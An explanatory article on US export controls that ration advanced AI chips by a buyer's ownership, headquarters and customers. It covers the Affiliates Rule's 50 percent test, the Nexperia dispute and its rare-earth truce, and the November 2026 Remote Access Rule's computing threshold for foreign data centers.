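# Restricting access to chips and computing power because of a firm's ties to rivals

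## What it means to make access depend on a firm's ties

Advanced AI chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts who may have them, increasingly based on a buyer's ties: who owns and controls the company, where its parent is headquartered, whom it serves and whose products it uses. Other governments, including China's, set similar conditions, as do some companies that sell chips, computing power or AI models.

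Suppose two cloud companies in Singapore order identical Nvidia servers. One belongs to an American group, and its supplier can ship without a license so long as it files monthly reports with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The other belongs to Singaporean investors, and under a rule in force since 19 November 2026 its supplier needs a license from BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the requirement and the American exemption. The Straits Times, in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a two-tier market, with easier access for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The supplier also needs a license to ship to either company, even the American-owned one, if it knows that the company will rent a large block of the chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani,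 a real Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Nvidia has since halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project.

### Why a government can ration AI chips

A refusal to sell matters only if the buyer cannot easily go elsewhere, and the most powerful AI chips have few suppliers. A handful of companies design them, with Nvidia well ahead. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, or contract manufacturer. Very few foundries can make chips this advanced, and the most important is TSMC in Taiwan. The foundries in turn depend on specialized machines, materials and design software, each sold by only a few companies. China is building substitutes, including Huawei's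 Ascend line of AI chips, but CNA reports that leading Chinese AI laboratories still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training.

American technology is used at nearly every stage of chip production. BIS notes in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that many of the chips it controls are made outside the United States by manufacturers that rely on US software, technology or tools. That reliance gives the US government some control over chips that never enter the country.

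### How US export control works

The governing rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

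The exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and the reasons for controlling it, and then looks up the destination on a chart of countries. A mark in the relevant cell means that the transaction requires a license, so it is illegal unless BIS approves it first or a standing exception applies. The exporter then checks the recipient (the end user) and the purpose (the end use). BIS keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a license. The checks on recipients and purposes can cover goods too ordinary to appear on the Commerce Control List, and the standing exceptions generally don't apply. A company on the Entity List may therefore need a license for something that an unlisted company in the same city can buy without one.

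BIS can approve exports that require a license, and it publishes how it intends to treat applications. According to A&O Shearman's summary of the November 2026 rules, BIS presumes that it will deny applications to send most advanced chips to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. It considers applications to send certain weaker chips to China case by case and presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates.

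Several of these duties depend on what the seller knows, which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller who notices a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, has to resolve it before shipping. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records a penalty of about $252 million against the toolmaker Applied Materials for unlicensed shipments to a listed Chinese company. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

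US jurisdiction extends beyond goods made in America, and these controls would do little about AI chips if it didn't. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes what the regulations cover. US-origin goods remain subject to them anywhere in the world. Foreign goods are covered if they contain enough controlled American content, which for most goods and destinations means more than 25 percent of their value. The foreign direct product rule requires no American content. It covers certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, and also items from a foreign plant in which an essential piece of equipment (testing equipment counts as essential) is itself such a product.

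If a Taiwanese foundry makes an AI chip for a buyer in Malaysia, and a machine on the production line was built from listed American technology, the chip satisfies the product half of the rule. It also satisfies the destination half, which has covered the whole world for advanced computing chips since January 2025. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and whether the sale needs a license depends on the five facts.

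In 2020, BIS applied this rule to a single customer, Huawei, bringing any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei under US controls. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Bosch sold roughly $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its listed affiliates without licenses. The sensors were a kind used in phones and cars. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to a BIS penalty of about $36 million.

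### How the chip rules moved from places to firms

The first Trump administration mostly named particular Chinese companies, and the Biden administration added controls by technology and by country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The main steps on AI chips since then are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, when they are bound for China.
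- October 2023: BIS covers more countries and adds a headquarters test, which catches a firm anywhere in the world if its own head office, or that of its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain), is in Macau or a D:5 country.
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing with three tiers of countries.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and will not enforce it.
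- September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List to firms that listed parties own by half or more, though a suspension that began that November now runs through 10 January 2027.
- November 2026: the Remote Access Rule requires licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that rent computing power on a large scale to firms with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

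The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Renting was harder to restrict. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that a provider of computing capacity falls outside the EAR because it ships nothing to the user. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip for its Singapore office could apparently rent time on the same chip from a provider there.

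### The kinds of tie

Ownership by a named party is the simplest test to state. It depends on how much of the buyer belongs to a company the government has already put on a list. Anyone with that list and an accurate share register can apply the test, but accurate registers are not always available.

A headquarters test doesn't require a list of restricted firms. It would therefore catch the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing software company that has never been blacklisted. That subsidiary would pass an ownership test like the Affiliates Rule's, because no listed party owns it. A Dubai parts dealer owned by a listed Dubai trading house would fail the ownership test but pass the headquarters test. A government worried about both kinds of firm therefore needs both tests.

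A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it, for example by holding 40 percent of the votes and the right to choose the directors. When BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, it treated a significant minority stake as a red flag that calls for more inquiry, but not as a bar. Under the Remote Access Rule, data centers are expected to check whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS's stated reason is to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026).

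The other two ties are to a firm's customers and suppliers. A firm with no Chinese shareholders can still lose access because of its clients. The Remote Access Rule applies above a quantity of computing power that the National Law Review equates with 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it also covers clients who train or supply models for a restricted company. A firm can also get into trouble for what it buys. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR and advised companies to confirm first that the chips had all the necessary authorizations. A government can go further and make a firm remove a rival country's equipment before it may buy at all.

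### What a firm is and what it does

Some conditions on access depend on a firm's ownership or headquarters, while others depend on its conduct. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, provided, among other things, that the Chinese purchaser had adopted export compliance procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The text in the Federal Register also requires the purchaser to screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. A company based in Beijing can meet the conditions for purchasers without moving its headquarters.

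The customer test depends on both conduct and status. A firm chooses whom to serve, but the customer's status determines whether that choice is allowed. The test can also take effect long after chips are delivered. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under a new license requirement if the data center starts renting them to a restricted company.

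Conditions on a firm's conduct look fairer than tests of its status, and they give the firm a reason to behave well, but compliance is hard to check. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, and that Chinese industrial policy blurs the line between civilian and military organizations. Regulators can verify where a firm has its head office much more easily than whether it keeps a promise about how its servers are used, which probably explains much of the appeal of status tests.

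It also matters whether the firm can end the tie. A data center can drop a client, and a buyer can replace a supplier's equipment, though both cost money. An ownership tie ends when the owner sells, but the restricted firm may have no say in that decision. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers, while Huawei reportedly moved some of its research teams and advanced technology into the new company. Whether the sale ended the tie or evaded the restriction depends on how much of Huawei moved to Honor. A firm whose founders, staff and customers are all in Hangzhou has no comparable way to avoid a restriction based on where it is headquartered. It could register a new parent company in Singapore, but BIS now tells data centers to check who controls companies set up that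 way.

### Commands and choices

When a government sets the condition, the seller must comply regardless of its own view of the buyer. The main justification is military. BIS argued in its 2024 rule that advanced chips could help China modernize its forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance. It also pointed to China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between commercial research and defense. If that description is right, a firm's civilian business is weak evidence about where its chips will end up. The second justification is that blacklisted firms can evade controls by buying through companies that are not on the list. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that some of the Chinese firms BIS listed in September 2025 had allegedly supplied controlled equipment to SMIC, a listed chipmaker.

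The main worry is guilt by association. BIS puts a company on the Entity List because of what that company has done or might do. It makes no such finding about a subsidiary covered by an ownership or headquarters test, and the subsidiary may have done nothing wrong. BIS answers that exporters can always apply for a license. That option helps, but less where the agency starts from a presumption of denial.

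A supplier can also refuse customers whom the law would let it serve, to protect its business or its reputation. In *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, Leon relays CNBC reporting that Nvidia's sellers have told cloud companies they cannot buy chips if any of the computing power goes to Chinese clients, whereas Nvidia's previous limit was half. The legal threshold is hundreds of chips. Fear of penalties could explain why the sellers' rule is stricter than the law, in which case the government is partly responsible for it.

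The worry is that suppliers will abuse their market power. A customer refused by a small seller can soon buy elsewhere, but the scarcity that lets Washington ration AI chips also makes a refusal by Nvidia very hard to get around. A private company doesn't have to publish its criteria or hear appeals, and it may refuse a customer for commercial reasons while citing caution.

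## Majority ownership by a blacklisted firm: the US Affiliates Rule and Nexperia

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could usually keep buying American goods through a subsidiary. BIS applied each listing to the named company and its branches, which are legally part of it. A separately incorporated subsidiary was "legally distinct", so the parent's listing did not require exporters to get a license to supply it, even if the parent owned every share. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the agency revised in November 2025, states that a subsidiary acting as an agent, front or shell for its listed parent is probably breaking the law. BIS also encourages exporters to make sure that goods for an affiliate are not going to the parent.

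BIS could always add a subsidiary to the list by name, and often did. In explaining the new rule in the Federal Register (2025), it wrote that this took substantial effort and that listed companies could respond by creating more foreign companies. Each listing needs a majority vote of the End-User Review Committee, made up of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and sometimes the Treasury, while registering a new company can take a few days.

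The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, restricted any foreign company at least half-owned by listed parties, so BIS no longer had to name each subsidiary. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions and has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons own at least half of it. BIS reasoned that exporters already check ownership to comply with OFAC's rule, so the same threshold would add less work than a new one.

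### Counting to 50 percent

The rule counts shares held by owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List, and part of the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons. The exporter adds up these shares even if the owners are unrelated. In BIS's example, one listed owner holds 35 percent of a firm and another holds 15 percent. The rule covers the firm because their combined share is 50 percent. If either owner sold one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the total would fall to 49 percent and the rule would no longer apply.

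The rule can cover a company even when a listed firm's indirect economic share of it is below 50 percent. Suppose a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a factory. The listed company's economic share of the factory is only 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5), but the rule covers the factory, according to a BIS answer quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter starts at the top of the chain and checks whether restricted owners hold at least half of each company in turn. If they do, that company counts as restricted, and its whole stake in the next company down counts toward the total there. Otherwise, none of its stake counts.

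The rule can produce odd results. It covers a company at the bottom of a chain of four successive 50 percent holdings, even though the listed company at the top is entitled to only about 6 percent of its profits. But if a listed company owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns all of a factory, it is entitled to 49 percent of the factory's profits and the rule doesn't cover the factory.

The method is easy to get wrong. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, made a mistake in a similar calculation in its formal comment to BIS. In its example, one listed company holds 30 percent of a firm, and an intermediate company, half owned by another listed company, holds 25 percent. The council halved the 25 percent to 12.5, reached a total of 42.5 percent, and put the firm below the threshold. BIS's method counts the full 25 percent, which brings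 the total to 55 percent. The council's comment asked for a clearer method, and its mistake supports that request.

The rule's total includes ownership stakes but not control, so a listed company can hold 49 percent of a firm and appoint most of its board without bringing the firm under the rule.

| Holdings | Listed owners' economic share | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies hold 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
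| Two listed companies hold 30% and 19% | 49% | No, but a red flag |
| A listed company owns 50% of a company that owns 50% of the firm | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a company that owns all of the firm | 49% | No, but a red flag |
| A listed company holds 49% and appoints the board | 49% | No, but a red flag |

### What sellers have to do

Some listed companies need a license for everything subject to the EAR, while others need one only for items on the Commerce Control List. A firm with several listed owners faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them, however small that owner's stake. In Baker McKenzie's example, a firm owned 2 percent by a company on the Entity List and 48 percent by one on the Military End-User List faces the Entity List restrictions. Nixon Peabody (2025), another law firm, considers the BIS rule significantly broader than the OFAC rule it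 was modeled on, both for this reason and because the BIS rule adds up stakes across different lists.

A small stake can also extend US export controls to foreign-made goods, through the special foreign direct product rules for Huawei and some other listed companies. If Huawei owned 10 percent of a joint venture and another listed company owned 40 percent, the special rule for Huawei would apply to the whole venture. A Taiwanese manufacturer using American machines would have to find out about the 10 percent stake before it shipped to the venture.

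Liability is strict, so a seller who ships to a covered company without a license violates the rule even if it didn't know who owned the customer. BIS does consider the seller's knowledge when it sets the penalty. Under Red Flag 29, a new item in the agency's guidance, a seller who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer has to find out how much. If it can't, it has to apply for a license or find an exception. If BIS finds while reviewing the application that the stake is below half, it tells the seller that no license is necessary.

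ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* complained that BIS had not explained how much checking it expects of a seller who sees no sign of trouble. The government's screening list isn't enough, because it shows the listed parties but not the companies they own. Sellers can also use commercial databases, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warned that none has complete ownership data and doubted that full compliance would be feasible if BIS enforced the rule strictly.

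The rule applies only to foreign companies, so a blacklisted Chinese company's American subsidiary can keep buying in the United States, though it would still need a license to send controlled goods to its parent.

A foreign subsidiary can ask for an exclusion if it poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. BIS expected about 35 such requests a year. The End-User Review Committee adds a company to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to change an entry. A single department can therefore block an exclusion and keep a harmless subsidiary under restrictions that the committee never voted to place on it.

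### Ownership or control

The main argument for counting shares is that it gives a definite answer. Whether one company controls another may depend on voting agreements, vetoes, loans or the loyalties of a few directors, and outsiders seldom see the documents. Two careful exporters could disagree about who controls the same customer. Under a control test with strict liability, a seller would be penalized for misjudging an arrangement it had no way to discover.

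Ownership suits OFAC's purpose better than BIS's. OFAC freezes property, and a sanctioned person's shares in a company are property. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that its requirements are not focused on property. It wants to stop subsidiaries from passing goods to their listed parents, and whether a subsidiary does so depends on who runs it.

The US-China Business Council illustrated this criticism with two cases. The rule covers a joint venture in which two unrelated listed companies each own 30 percent and neither has control. It doesn't cover a company when its single listed owner holds 49 percent and runs it through special rights. The council suggested covering a company only if one listed party owns half of it or otherwise controls it. That would exempt the joint venture and cover the company with the 49 percent owner.

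A control test is a sensible correction in principle, but the council's main complaint is that exporters can't get reliable information about ownership in China, and information about control is even harder to get. The test would be much easier for a government with intelligence agencies to apply than for a parts distributor with a database subscription.

BIS has exporters count shares and make extra inquiries about large minority stakes and shared directors, while the committee can list a company by name if a listed party controls it with less than half of the shares. A fixed ownership threshold is probably the right rule for exporters. But a listed company can still cut its stake in an affiliate to 49 percent, keep control of the board and carry on as before until the committee notices, so BIS still has to do the case-by-case work it hoped the rule would save. BIS also asked whether the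 threshold should be lower. A 25 percent threshold would make evasion harder, but it would also cover many more companies that no listed party controls.

### How many companies, and at what cost

The US-China Business Council estimated, without giving a method, that the rule directly covered more than 20,000 Chinese companies. BIS forecast only 245 additional license applications a year. Both figures could be right if most of these companies buy little that is subject to the EAR, or if exporters drop doubtful customers instead of applying for licenses. The council's comment describes exporters pausing or ending business with customers whose ownership they couldn't establish. If this was common, the number of applications understates what the rule cost American sellers and how much supply it took away from Chinese buyers.

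In its most striking example, the council said that some civilian hospitals in China carry military designations, and that sellers who couldn't work out who owned them had stopped shipping even ordinary goods such as laboratory reagents. The council didn't name any hospitals or say how many shipments were delayed. Still, ArentFox Schiff reports that BIS had expressly declined to treat hospitals differently from other companies. The council also cited its own survey, in which 56 percent of responding members said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of export controls. It ran the survey before the rule came out, so the figure reflects the effect of earlier controls.

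The council's proposed remedies included a safe harbor for a seller who had collected official registry extracts, an ownership report from a reputable data provider and a sworn statement from the customer. The seller could then rely on the result for a year. The council also wanted BIS to exempt goods that are not on the Commerce Control List and to publish a list of covered affiliates. A public list seems the most useful of these, since otherwise thousands of exporters must each research the same companies. Even an incomplete list would help, if BIS made clear that unlisted companies could still be covered.

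BIS received 29 comments and has not yet answered them. There is also little experience to judge the rule by, because it was in force for only 42 days and the federal government shut down on the third. ArentFox Schiff noted that BIS was not processing license applications during the shutdown. An exporter who did everything the rule required could still be left without a decision, so some of the disruption companies reported may have come from the shutdown.

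### Nexperia

Nexperia, the best-known company subject to the rule, is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands. It makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in enormous numbers, and does not make AI chips. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The restrictions did not cover Nexperia because it was a legally distinct subsidiary, but any rule based on majority ownership would extend them to it.

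The Dutch government knew this well before the rule came out. According to an October 2025 ruling by the Enterprise Chamber, which hears company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, US officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that Zhang's position was a problem. They said Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace him to qualify for an exemption. Under the rule as BIS published it, a new chief executive would not have changed Nexperia's status, because Wingtech would still have owned it. Replacing Zhang could only have helped Nexperia win an exclusion. Control of a company can therefore determine whether it wins an exclusion, even though control plays no part in the 50 percent calculation.

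BIS's rule took effect on 29 September. The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law on essential supplies, to forbid Nexperia to make major changes to its assets, business or staff without approval. Wingtech kept its shares in Nexperia. According to Jha (2025), the Dutch government feared that Wingtech planned to move European production to China.

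The next day, the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang at the request of Nexperia's European managers. It soon transferred the voting rights to an independent administrator. The managers said Zhang had a conflict of interest because he had made Nexperia order wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from a Shanghai factory he owned. According to the October ruling, the orders came to as much as $200 million for the year, but Nexperia needed at most about $80 million worth.

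China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent roughly 70 percent of its products to China for packaging, the step in which a factory cuts the wafers into chips and encases them. The ban therefore cut European and American carmakers off from a European supplier. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada.

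China began to grant exemptions in November, and Karremans suspended the Dutch order on the 19th. By then the company had split in practice. The Chinese unit had told its staff to ignore instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, and the head office had stopped sending wafers to the packaging plant in Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid.

The timing suggests that the Affiliates Rule was the main cause of these events, since the Dutch order came one day after the rule. The June warning also gave the Dutch government and Nexperia's European managers a strong reason to want Zhang out. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, and Nexperia (2026) maintains that it went to court with the "sole purpose" of stopping severe mismanagement. Both had reasons to say this whatever their motives, so their statements are weak evidence of why they acted.

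The terms of the rule are better evidence. BIS had issued a temporary license, due to last until about the end of November, for shipments to covered affiliates in many allied countries, including the Netherlands. BIS suspended the whole rule before the license expired, so suppliers could ship to Nijmegen throughout. The license did not cover Nexperia's plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. The rule had hardly affected Nexperia in Europe when the Dutch government intervened, so the government was acting on what the rule might do.

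The dispute continued after the rule was suspended, which suggests that the rule was not its only cause. On 11 February 2026, three months into the rule's suspension, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been well run. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* records that it ordered a formal inquiry, kept Zhang suspended and left the shares under outside management. The alleged self-dealing would have been a matter for a Dutch court whatever the American rule was.

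The Affiliates Rule probably explains why the confrontation came to a head that week, but it explains much less about why Nexperia's managers and owner fell out or why carmakers ran short of chips. The more immediate causes of the shortage were the export ban China imposed in response to the Dutch order and then the break between Nexperia's Nijmegen headquarters and its Dongguan plant.

The dispute is unresolved. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in late 2025 and, as Jha reports, separately challenged the government's intervention. After the February ruling, Nexperia said in *Update on company developments* (2026) that the inquiry would probably last several months, while Vimal (2026), in *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place*, saw no sign of a new shortage. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* reported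 that Wingtech's share price had fallen about 30 percent since the end of September. In May 2026 Nexperia was responding to another court case that Wingtech had announced, which had not yet gone to trial.

### Trading the rule for rare earths

The United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Mondaq (2026), Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Squire Patton Boggs adds that China also agreed to issue general licenses for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. In its fact sheet on the deal, the White House promised that trade from Nexperia's Chinese plants would also resume.

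BIS put the suspension into effect on 10 November 2025, initially for a year. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) mentions neither China nor the truce. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce but did not say whether it covered the rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), companies were left to assume that it did. BIS published the formal extension on 9 November 2026, the last day of the original suspension, and China extended its side of the truce the same day. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the requirements will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

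For now, the old standard applies to exporters again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises them that the duty under Red Flag 29 still applies, but this looks mistaken because BIS suspended the amendments to the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. That leaves only BIS's older advice to take extra care with affiliates of listed companies.

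In September 2025 BIS, after consulting four other departments, determined that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later it brought that standard back as part of a trade deal, without suggesting that the danger had passed.

There is a reasonable case for suspending the rule. A government may accept one risk to reduce another, and American arms makers need rare-earth magnets too. The United States can also restore the rule, and that prospect gives China a reason to keep exporting. In the meantime, BIS can still list individual subsidiaries. On this view, suspending the rule for 14 months may have done more for security than enforcing it would have.

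But the terms of the suspension don't look like the result of a security assessment. Freshfields notes that the suspension covers every affiliate, not only Chinese ones. A listed Russian company's subsidiaries therefore benefit from a deal with Beijing, unless other sanctions cover them. Listed companies have also had more than a year's notice of the exact threshold, which is ample time to reduce their stakes below it.

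China has learned that restricting minerals can get an American export control lifted, so it is more likely to respond to the next control in the same way. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, includes interviews with Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but by lifting a control under pressure, Washington has made the charge harder to answer.

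Allies have a different reason for doubt. American officials warned The Hague in June 2025 that the rule was coming and told it what Nexperia would have to change. That autumn, while the Dutch government was still in a confrontation with China, Washington suspended the rule in a deal with China. Another government that receives such a warning may wait to see whether the rule lasts. If BIS lets the suspension lapse, the rule will cover Nexperia again on 11 January 2027, unless Wingtech has given up its majority or the committee has granted an exclusion.

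## Headquarters and rented computing power: the US remote access rule of November 2026

The headquarters test covers Chinese companies that the Affiliates Rule misses because no listed company owns them. It took effect on 17 November 2023 as section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, which requires a license to send advanced AI chips "for an entity" with its head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the aim was to keep firms in those countries from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

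The test seemed to leave Chinese companies free to rent the chips abroad. Data centers near China grew to meet this demand, and National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the most advanced American chips. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, though companies had less reason to smuggle them while renting looked lawful.

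The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the test for the main AI chips out of section 744.23, so the rule's withdrawal later raised doubt about whether the test still applied, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains. When BIS announced the withdrawal in May 2025, it told sellers that a customer's access to computing power could be a red flag, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. It also pointed them to data centers larger than 10 megawatts, but it set no limit on renting.

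The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. The Remote Access Rule formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, removing its tiers of countries and its export control on the most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### What section 744.24 requires

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, if the exporter knows that the chip is going to a foreign data center that gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A covered company is one that would fail the headquarters test. None of the usual exceptions apply. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to most advanced chips bound for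 China itself.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips that covered companies have access to. BIS did not convert the threshold into a number of chips, but dividing it by National Law Review's estimates of the TPP of common chips gives approximate counts.

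| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Chips that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |

If a Beijing software company rents 222 B300 chips in Johor, Malaysia, it has access to 11,988,000 TPP, and section 744.24 does not apply. One more chip brings the total to 12,042,000, and the data center's supplier needs a license for its next delivery. Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72, so a customer who rents whole racks could rent at most three (216 chips) before the license requirement applied.

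The threshold of 12 million TPP is low by recent standards. The Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice as much. The threshold also becomes stricter with each generation of chips unless BIS raises it, since 12 million TPP covers 757 H100s but only 222 B300s.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect it. On a plain reading, a company that rents 223 B300s for a week crosses the threshold, while one that rents 222 for five years does not, even though it can do about 260 times as much computing. A limit on total computation would be a better measure of the risk if the concern is training large models, but a data center would have to meter its customers' use to apply it.

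Because a customer might try to stay under the limit by renting from several places, BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers separate sites networked to share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so splitting one cluster between two buildings does not avoid the limit. Ten unconnected providers could apparently each rent 222 chips to the same Beijing company without breaking the rule. That arrangement would suit a company that wants to run a finished model for many users, but it would be much less useful for training a large model, which usually needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

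### The customer's customers

BIS expects a chip seller to find out who logs in to a data center in Johor, although the seller cannot see this itself. To show that it lacked knowledge of a forbidden use, the seller has to obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

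If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Red Flag 29 in the Affiliates Rule was milder because it applied only to a seller who already knew that a listed company held a stake in the customer. Under section 744.24, the seller has to ask even when nothing looks wrong. The presumption also treats a data center that is hiding something the same as one that has promised its clients confidentiality.

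The duty to ask is wider than the license requirement. Whether a license is needed depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its head office, but the data center must also check who controls the customer. If a Beijing investor holds 30 percent of a Singapore company and chooses its directors, the data center has to discover this. It isn't obvious that a license is needed, though, because the head office is in Singapore and a 30 percent shareholder may not be a "parent". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, the rule avoids the main weakness of the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent test, but exporters have to determine who controls a customer, which is vaguer than who owns it, and they face a presumption against them if they can't.

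The rule extends to customers with no Chinese owners. BIS writes in the preamble that a customer from elsewhere has access "for" a covered company when it trains models for that company, takes part in such training, or supplies the company with models. (BIS now calls AI "super intelligence", so the text refers to "SI models".) A Singapore start-up that rents 300 B300s to build a model for a Shanghai bank would bring the data center it rents from under the rule.

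It makes sense to include this case, since a Chinese company that wants a model may not care who rents the chips. But the words "providing SI models" could cover a great deal. A European developer might rent thousands of chips in Norway to serve the public and have one Chinese manufacturer among its subscribers. The wording that Holland & Knight quote doesn't make clear whether only the computing power used for that subscriber counts toward the 12 million, which would be sensible, or whether everything the developer rents does.

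BIS made one exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products or videos to show a user. ByteDance could in principle rent any number of chips abroad to rank videos on TikTok, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the exception excludes any system that generates new content and covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting. The chips that rank videos can also train a chatbot, so someone has to monitor what runs on them. The data center would do that monitoring, but it is paid by the customer it would monitor.

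### Chips already in place

The rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator who had no part in importing them. If a data center in Thailand that has served only Thai companies takes on a large Chinese client, BIS treats the change as a "transfer" of the chips within Thailand, and the operator needs a license. A seller who ships without a license must now also tell the buyer about this, according to a separate summary in National Law Review (2026).

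If a data center was already serving covered companies above the threshold, its operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. An application still pending at BIS on that date is apparently not enough. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so this first deadline will probably pass before BIS has answered any criticism.

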